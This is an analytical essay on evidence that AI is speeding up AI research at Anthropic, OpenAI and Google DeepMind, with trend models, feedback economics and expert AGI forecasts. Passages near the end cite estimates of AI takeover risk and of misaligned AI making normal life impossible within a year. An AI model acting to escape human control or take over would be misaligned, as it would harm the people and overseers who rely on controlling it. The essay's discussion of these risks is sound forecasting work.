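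Counting code avoids asking people for their impressions, but programmers can write more code than a project needs, and AI makes extra code easy to produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Even so, Thomas Kwa argues in a note for METR that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

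The figures also provide a test of METR's conclusion. If progress is twice as fast and AI causes 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would bring the pace to 1.8x. In the model above, that takes a labour uplift of nearly 8x, which anyone who accepts the doubling has to explain. If the true pace is 1.3x, an uplift of about 2.3x would be enough. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with either figure, but someone who believes that Anthropic's staff are only two or three times as productive should doubt that AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress.

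### What Anthropic told the public in August

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accompanied the assessment. Anthropic had said in the risk report, published in August, that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in this judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that models were scoring too well for the tests to measure further improvement.

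Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report that was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was that progress had sped up by a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from one of the private report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

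The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it as a threshold in its safety policy. By Cotra's account, the company crosses the threshold when its overall capabilities are advancing, or about to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that it already had.

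In its companion review, METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both judgements can be true because a warning threshold is useful only if a company reaches it before the danger becomes serious.

The evidence had improved since Anthropic's February risk report. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company for relying on a small staff survey with leading or coarse questions, and for counting a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released the model in question. It also objected that Anthropic had focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before that point.

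### OpenAI's account of itself

OpenAI has published more about its research than Google DeepMind has, but no outside assessment comparable to METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set a year earlier. The company defines such an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to train larger systems. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

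OpenAI's researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments. For every eight-hour day a person in its research organisation works, AI agents run for the equivalent of 3.1 such days. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this measures running time rather than discoveries or productivity. An agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding a better algorithm. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

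A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), covers how much staff use agents and spend on them, how staff spend their own time, how many experiments they run, and how the company's models score on a capability index. Spending on agents and the number of experiments can both rise without affecting progress. The index comes closer to measuring the pace of progress, but it cannot show whether AI caused a change.

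Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that AI agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks in inference, the process of running a trained model. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day, so a lack of money alone does not explain these results.

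These figures seem to conflict with the September announcement, because a system that can do several days' work should manage more than half of tasks lasting a few hours. The qualifiers "well-defined" and "under human direction" may explain the difference, since a researcher can choose suitable tasks for an agent and correct it along the way. With that help, an agent could be very useful and still fail most of the time when working alone. OpenAI's intern is therefore much further from replacing researchers than its name suggests.

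### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

In October, Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion from METR. In its safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company wrote that there "is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. The two findings are compatible, because AI can save time on individual steps without doing much to speed up the whole process.

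Human involvement is weak evidence against acceleration. A programmer who gives an AI two instructions and accepts the result is still involved, even if the work took ten minutes instead of a day. The finding about end-to-end acceleration is more informative because it concerns the pace itself. It suggests that any productivity gain had not yet been large enough, or had not lasted long enough, to raise the pace noticeably.

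Six weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the report. In a Financial Times interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that AI was helping staff design models, produce training data and find faults, and that the company had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu did not suggest that the process ran without people.

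Both accounts could be true. AI can contribute a lot to progress without speeding it up, if the company needs the extra help just to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Frequent releases are also poor evidence of acceleration, because a company can release four versions of one advance in five weeks. However, models released after the October report may have benefited from AI in ways it was too early to cover. No measurement of the pace supports the interview, so it isn't enough to discard Google DeepMind's last report, though it is a reason to watch the next one.

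### Reasons to overstate and understate

An AI company seeking investors has a reason to make its technology appear to be improving itself. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's figures on automated coding were unaudited and came days after the company filed to go public. The figures included a rise from 26% to 76% in six months in success on the hardest and least-specified coding tasks. Faster progress may also help a company recruit researchers, and it supports the case that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September for slowing the whole industry.

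The same company may want to report less acceleration elsewhere. Crossing a threshold in its own safety policy raises questions about whether its safeguards are good enough and may prompt governments to intervene. Rivals could also learn from the details of what works. These pressures are strongest in safety reports, and the two reports with cautious headlines, Anthropic's in August and Google DeepMind's in October, were both safety reports. Kavukcuoglu's stronger statement came in a newspaper interview. This pattern is a reason to compare what a company tells different audiences, though it does not show that anybody was dishonest.

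METR also needs companies to keep granting it access, which might make it reluctant to embarrass them, and its work attracts more attention if AI is accelerating. Its published conclusions went further than Anthropic's public statement and included a complaint about that statement's wording, so there is little sign that the need for access softened them. The redactions are a bigger problem, because they prevent other researchers from finding honest mistakes.

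### One company over one year

The Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher milestones concern what a leading AI company would choose to do, and the first company to reach them need not wait for its rivals. If Anthropic really is accelerating, an early arrival therefore remains possible despite Google DeepMind's finding of no significant acceleration. But that finding suggests that heavy use of AI does not automatically produce the same speed-up at every company. An estimate for the whole industry should probably be closer to the 1.4x for all developers than to Anthropic's 1.9x.

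The recent trend covers only one year and a handful of Anthropic's models, so one unusually good or bad model can change the slope considerably. The larger Mythos models also arrived in the same year that the use of AI in research grew, which makes their effects hard to separate. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Forecasters who project the speed-up forward therefore mostly cannot check the reasoning behind that finding.

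Scores from Anthropic's next few models should make it easier to tell whether the past year's faster growth on the index was a one-off. Scores will rise by about 14 or 15 points in six months if growth continues at 29 points a year, but by only about seven or eight if it returns to its old rate. That difference is several times larger than the gap of less than two points that dprkay noticed between what seem to be versions of the same model, so it should be visible by the middle of 2027 if Anthropic publishes the scores.

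## Forecasts made by extrapolating trends and modelling feedback

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster has to know how capable AI is now, how capable it must become to reach the milestone, and how quickly it is closing the gap. METR's work at Anthropic mostly concerns the speed of progress. The AI Futures Model combines estimates of all three and allows the speed to change as AI takes over more of the research.

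### How the model produces a date

The model works with effective compute, and the calculation has five steps:

1. The forecasters project the leading company's chips and research staff, which determine how fast effective compute would grow without help from AI.
2. They pick a measure of coding ability that rises with effective compute, and estimate the value it would have for an Automated Coder. This gives the effective compute that the milestone requires.
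3. The model calculates how much AI speeds up coding along the way. Faster coding allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, so effective compute grows faster and the milestone comes sooner.
4. After that, progress depends more on "research taste", or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. AI's taste rises with effective compute until it is good enough for a Superhuman AI Researcher, and each gain again speeds up the next.
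5. The forecasters repeat the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain numbers. The share of runs that reach a milestone by a given date is the model's probability for that date.

The original measure of coding ability was METR's time horizon, and nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put it at about 125 years of human work, according to a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it at three years. If horizons double every 5.5 months, as both then assumed, the horizon takes about 30 months to grow from three years to 125. Their median dates for an Automated Coder were roughly that far apart, although they disagreed about other inputs too.

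The forecasters also think that each doubling may take less time than the one before. They reason that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. A physicist objected in the same discussion that an infinite horizon is unnecessary, because a ten-year horizon exceeds the programming one person does in a career.

Small differences in this assumption change the date a great deal. Suppose a milestone is 14 doublings away and the first takes four months.

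| Time each doubling takes | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|
| Always four months | 56 months |
| 5% less than the one before | 41 months |
| 10% less than the one before | 31 months |

In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa accepts the argument for an accelerating trend but warns that the AI Futures Model is highly sensitive to the exact rate of acceleration, on which there is little data. A statistical reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, makes a similar objection. Kwa also built a simpler version of the model with eight adjustable numbers. In February 2026, this version put the automation of 99% of AI research and development at about 2032, according to METR.

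### Three revisions before November

The December 2025 model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. The AI Futures Project attributed much of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. METR's figures, published 11 months later, concern this kind of early speed-up.

By April, coding agents had improved faster than the forecasters expected. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added results from newer models and cut the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 in Kokotajlo's forecast and 4.5 in Lifland's. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

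| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August the forecasters added two other ways to set the level needed for an Automated Coder. One uses the leading company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives a simple version, in which the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

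*t* = *d* × log₂( (*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1) )

Here *u* is the uplift now, *U* is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide, *d* is the doubling time and *t* is the time until the milestone. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2x now, an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder and a doubling time of five months. The part of the uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The table varies one estimate at a time.

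| Changed estimate | Date for an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| An Automated Coder needs 32x instead of 20x | September 2028 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months instead of five | November 2027 |
| Uplift is already 4x | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04x | April 2030 |

Raising the target to 32x delays the date by only four months, so the target matters less here than it did with time horizons. But the date now depends on today's uplift, and the table's values for that are based on evidence. Anthropic's staff reported 4x in a survey, while 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, is the low end of the results from METR's trial of programmers.

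Kokotajlo found that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, and the forecasters took this as mildly encouraging. The agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would provide, because all three methods use the same projections of effective compute and the forecasters chose many of the inputs by judgement.

They also remained very uncertain. Lifland's median was January 2030, with a 10% chance that the milestone would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had a median of January 2029. So even before METR's report, these forecasters did not rule out an Automated Coder within a year.

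### What changed in November

Lifland and colleagues convert METR's findings into a 1.7x acceleration caused by AI. A simple calculation gives about the same figure. If the pace is 1.9x, as on the capability index, and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone would raise the pace by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, to 1.72x. METR's rounder overall estimate of 2x would give 1.8x.

The difference between those two results is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's figures. Applying the same calculation to METR's low and high figures, 1.3x and 3x, gives 1.24x and 2.6x. If AI caused only 40% of a doubling, its contribution would be 1.4x.

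Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive one, the probability of an AI-driven acceleration of at least 1.7x by November 2026 was below 4%. When a measurement is that unlikely under a model, either the measurement or the model may be wrong. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 70% of the time if the acceleration were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Someone who fully trusted the August model would then raise the 4% to only about 23%. A forecaster would need more confidence in METR or less in the model to go much higher. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model but reached no strong conclusions about what had gone wrong.

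They then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Main assumption | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only runs with a 1.7x AI-driven acceleration in November 2026 count | February 2027 |
| Research taste | Taste keeps improving at the recent pace, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027, depending on how the forecasters treat uncertainty |
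| Research uplift per index point | Each point on the capability index brings a growing gain in uplift | July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago; December 2027 if staff reports are accurate |
| A simplified model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Better software alone can sustain runaway progress | Sometime in 2027 |
| Automation levels at Anthropic | Research tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
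| Self-reported labour uplift | Uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

All of the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount. Mowshowitz agrees with moving the forecasts earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

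The filtered model's date is the least convincing. Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's August runs had shown a 1.7x acceleration by November, so filtering keeps the runs with the most unusual combinations of inputs. In the typical run that passes the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. AI may have had that level of taste when there was a score to aim at, as in the TasteVal experiments, but the rejected papers in the test by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that it lacked it in open-ended research a few months earlier. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2x acceleration in May, the dates moved later, because the remaining runs had been speeding up less steeply.

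Several of the methods also share evidence, relying on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity, so a mistake in either would change several forecast dates at once. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

### When progress speeds itself up

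Most of the simple methods leave out feedback, and whether feedback would keep accelerating progress is a separate problem. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out the condition. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms, *T* the computing power used for training, *C* the capability of the resulting AI and *L* the amount of human research labour. Then

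*C* = *g*(*A* × *T*)

*Ȧ* = *f*(*A*, *C*, *L*)

where *Ȧ* is the rate at which algorithms improve. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. With no extra people or chips, progress in algorithms keeps accelerating if

*ε*(*Ȧ*, *A*) + *ε*(*Ȧ*, *C*) × *ε*(*C*, *A*) > 1

Each *ε* is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity in the brackets rises when the second rises by 1%. The term before the plus sign measures how past discoveries affect the rate of new ones. In industries from farming to computer chips, this term is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The product after the plus sign measures the feedback through AI. If the total is below 1, growth slows unless the company keeps adding people or chips. Automating all AI research therefore does not guarantee an explosion.

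Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's capability index, and that doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency. For each doubling of efficiency to lead to another, the 4.5 points it adds must double research effort, so each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, when it was doubtful that AI made programmers more productive. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive as scores rose by those 16 points, the gain was about 9% per point. A 1% improvement in algorithms would then eventually lead to another 0.56%, then 0.32% and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. Feedback would therefore more than double the effect of each discovery,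 but it would not make progress self-sustaining.

This "no" depends on uncertain inputs. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and labour is only part of research effort, so the true gain may be well below 9%. But the calculation also uses a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold. Changing only this input lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, and the condition is met. Research effort has probably grown faster too, which raises the threshold again. OpenAI, for example, reported that the share of its research computing that goes to coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months.

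The gain per point is probably also increasing, as newer models help researchers more than early ones did. The basic calculation also leaves out revenue. More capable AI earns more of it, which pays for more chips and data that improve AI further. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the economists who wrote the paper, say in a note for METR (2026) that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and they call the calibration "very loose".

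Crossing the threshold would not by itself mean AGI within a year. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* points out that when feedback is only just strong enough for explosive growth, the explosion may take many decades. The length of each feedback cycle also matters, because a company has to discover an improvement, train a new model with it and put that model to work on research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the length of this cycle quickly shrinks towards zero. In August, the AI Futures Project added training time to its model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

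Progress may also come in spurts. If software uses chips at 50% of their potential, AI can at most double that efficiency. AI will probably improve such easily measured parts of the work first, with progress then slowing until AI can help with the harder parts.

### Distance and speed

The arithmetic of arrival within a year is simpler than the models. Suppose a milestone is three years away at the old pace. At a steady 2x, AI gets there in 18 months. If the pace starts at 2x and doubles every year, the distance it covers in *t* years is

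*D* = 2 × (2^*t* − 1) / ln 2

If *D* is 3, *t* is 1.03 years, or about 12 months. The acceleration could instead fade. In the last column of the table, the pace starts at 2x and loses half of its extra speed each year, falling to 1.5x after one year and 1.25x after two.

| Distance at the old pace | Steady 2x | 2x, doubling yearly | 2x, fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 5 months | 7 months |
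| 2 years | 12 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| 3 years | 18 months | 12 months | 23 months |
| 5 years | 30 months | 17 months | 44 months |
| 10 years | 60 months | 26 months | 103 months |

Whether progress accelerates has little effect on when a nearby milestone arrives. A milestone that would take one year at the old pace arrives in five to seven months in every case. One that would take ten years at that pace arrives in anywhere from about two years to more than eight.

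The same formula shows how far away a milestone can be and still arrive within 12 months. Measured in years of progress at the old pace, the limit is one year if nothing has sped up, 1.4 years at the 1.4x that METR found for all developers, two years at a steady 2x, and 2.9 years if the pace starts at 2x and doubles over the year. Cotra argues that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within about a year. That can hold only if superintelligence is close enough, and nobody has measured the distance to a Superhuman AI Researcher, let alone to AGI.

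That number cannot be read from the capability index, because no score on the index corresponds to either milestone. The index's acceleration was also measured on well-specified tasks. If the last obstacle is judgement in open-ended research, and judgement is improving at 1.2 times the old rate instead of twice the old rate, progress that would once have taken three years would take 30 months instead of 18.

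### Other explanations for the speed-up

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings, but later argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that the forecasters attribute too much of the faster pace to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would by itself raise the overall pace to about 1.24x. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more chips.

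Cotra's formula gives labour and experiments equal weight, so doubling the computing power for experiments halves the productivity gain needed from staff to explain a given pace. With that doubling, a speed-up that seems to require staff to be eight times as productive would require only a fourfold gain. This makes METR's doubling easier to believe, but it also makes it harder to infer a large effect from AI. It also weakens the forecast, because a company can double its supply of chips for experiments only a limited number of times.

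Tadepalli doubts the reported uplifts too. Anthropic's 12x figure came from informal polls that staff answered with emoji, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computing power, to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a labour uplift of about 1.3x and an overall acceleration of only 1.10x to 1.12x.

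That survey probably understates AI's total effect, because it compares new AI with AI from late 2025 and so leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. It also covers a different company, and Tadepalli thinks the true acceleration is somewhat higher. Still, the survey's question is better than asking people for a multiple, because it makes them think about what they would give up. Anthropic's staff could answer the same question, and a similar result would be strong evidence against the 1.7x figure.

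Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind's newest public models have caught up considerably with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, even though the company reported no comparable acceleration. If AI-driven research were already decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. This is weak evidence at best, since a company can also catch up by spending more or by learning from its rivals.

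### Limits on a longer run

Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't tell whether METR's unpublished evidence supports a lasting trend or a single jump. Kinniment and colleagues report that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve, so better measurements may not come soon.

A shortage of computing power could end an acceleration that began with better algorithms, because some algorithms bring large gains only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*. If *T* stays at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 20 does nothing. AI researchers could then keep finding better algorithms while their company had too few chips to benefit from them. But the economists suggest that researchers may have concentrated on methods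 that suit large training runs because their supply of chips kept growing. With a fixed supply, they might look for other methods.

Experiments could also be a bottleneck. A company with millions of AI researchers can make rapid progress on its existing chips if extra labour can substitute for experiments, but if every idea needs a large test, most of those researchers will be waiting for computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024, but two reasonable versions of their model gave different answers. The data also didn't cover any period when AI did much of the work.

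Training data is a further limit. Some researchers think most of the apparent progress in algorithms has come from better data. AI can generate programming and mathematics problems and check its own answers, but good data on how to run a hospital or negotiate a contract has to come partly from the real world. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow, checkable abilities than in broad ones, at least at first, although a discovery such as a way to learn from far fewer examples could quickly spread the gains to broader ones.

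This objection applies especially to the forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Tadepalli notes that METR's report concerns the automation of AI research and offers no evidence about how quickly an automated researcher could produce AI that outperforms experts in every other field. Suppose a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 70% chance of arriving in 2027. If Top-Expert-Dominating AI then has a 50% chance of following by the end of that year, its overall probability is 35%, the bottom of the forecasters' range. If that second chance is only 20%, the overall probability is 14%.

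## What experts and forecasters expect, and how earlier forecasts fared

Surveys and panels collect people's expectations instead of modelling AI progress. The probabilities people give for the end of 2027 range from a few per cent to more than 50%, and much of that range depends on who was asked, when, and about which event.

### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in autumn 2023. The 2,778 respondents, who had all published at leading AI venues, estimated when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task. Their combined estimate was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

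Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning thousands of answers into one date takes some judgement. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Suppose five researchers put the chance for 2027 at 0%, 0%, 1%, 9% and 40%. The average is 10% but the middle answer is 1%, so the average can reflect a minority who give much higher probabilities than the rest. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same milestone in a different way can also move the date by 10 to 15 years.

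In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI solved such a problem 21 months after the survey.

### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers. It also asks the same questions of the public and of "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. An early round included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

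The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panelists' estimates, from April and May 2026, of the chance that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, an AI had to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

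The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century. Assuming it does, the median expert put the chance of its arriving by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median date, on the same assumption, was 2047. Without that assumption, the expert figure for 2039 drops to 20% (0.8 × 25%), and the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

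The institute published no figure for the end of 2027. Spreading the 20% evenly over the years to 2039 gives about 1.5% a year, or roughly 2% by the end of 2027, but this is only a rough estimate. The question's criteria also make later dates more likely, because they exclude systems that exist only in a company's laboratory and systems that most panelists have not yet recognised as AGI.

The panel also answered before METR's assessment of Anthropic and before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. The share of its returning experts who thought AI would most likely matter as much by 2040 as a "technology of the century", such as electricity, had already risen from 38% in summer 2025 to 53% in spring 2026.

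One of the panel's short-range forecasts was nearly met before the survey closed. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty. Even someone who knew which expert to believe would still be very uncertain.

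Some of the panel's results are easy to misread. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of panelists would later choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then changed the wording after critics objected. A panelist who was certain that 23% of colleagues would choose "rapid" might think there was almost no chance that a majority would.

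For *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), METR, with the institute's help, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, if AI achieved certain test results. Questions like these are more useful because they can show whether people disagree about what AI will be able to do or about what would follow. However, eighteen people are too few to give reliable probabilities.

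### Forecasting platforms and markets

On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a prediction and revise it when news arrives. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus estimates for AGI moved from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, even for definitions that include robotics. Prediction markets, where people bet money, had central estimates in the 2030s when the review appeared in early 2026.

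Since then, the forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. None of these medians gives a probability for 2027.

### Who expects it soon

The shortest forecasts come from people who think AI is about to take over AI research. One of them is Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI do what people intend) and recently joined its board. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies do not slow down. His main reason was that automation is quickly increasing both the amount and the quality of labour going into AI research.

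Christiano also estimated the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at around 10%, the figure in the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In a lecture the same month, he spoke of a high risk of takeover within three years. Both claims differ from a forecast of AGI within a year, because a takeover requires AI that is powerful enough and that people have failed to control, and three years leaves more time for both. Dividing the 10% by the one-in-three estimate does not give the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, because only the 10% allows for a slowdown.

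The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gives a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI will make normal life impossible within a year, including through wars or biological weapons (quoted in wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*).

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he changed his mind in the autumn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 and thinks it could do so as early as 2027. His main reason is AI's progress in mathematics, from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

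The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research depends less on these abilities than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept may be worth more to them than a long list of proofs. AI companies mostly want methods that make training cheaper or models better, and they can test whether a method works. If Patel is right, AI could make a lot of progress in AI research through persistence and a wide knowledge of related fields.

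This is a good reason to expect many small improvements, but a weaker reason to expect large ones, because full-scale training runs are too expensive for anyone to do thousands of them to find out which idea works. In the tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues, models in 2026 also fell short when a project needed a new idea.

Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. Mowshowitz is a little less confident, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

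The heads of the main AI companies have given early dates for AGI for some time. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts, summarises their position in January 2025 as a 25% chance of AGI by 2026. Company heads see the next generation of models before anyone else, but their definition of AGI was unclear.

### Who does not, and why

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks it is as likely as not that work will be fully automated by 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil and Kokotajlo trace their disagreement mainly to whether feedback between better AI and better algorithms could bring many years' worth of progress without more chips or real-world data. Erdil puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

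Erdil still expects a lot from 2027, including AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. The two also agreed that a 20% chance would be enough to require serious planning.

Nathan Lambert, who studies and writes about language models, expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train models on large numbers of chips. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he suggests that researchers at AI companies see their engineering speeding up enormously and conclude that AI will soon outdo them at everything. Lambert thinks that making experiments easier won't change the nature of the models much. On this view, METR's finding of faster progress on well-specified tasks could be correct even if AGI is not much closer.

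Several sceptics point out that current models, unlike employees, are poor at learning from months of feedback, remembering what went wrong and getting better at a particular job. Patel has argued this for a year and a half, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he still maintains that it limits how useful models are, but he expects automated AI research to find a remedy. Kokotajlo similarly thinks that the large amount of data AI now needs in order to learn will shrink fairly quickly once research accelerates.

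The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI can invent the missing ability without already having it. If scored experiments in a data centre are enough to develop it, the obstacle the sceptics have identified may cause a delay of months. If it takes long experience of hospitals, courts or factories, the data will arrive only as fast as those institutions work. Tadepalli finds it plausible that hard-to-score work will be a bottleneck.

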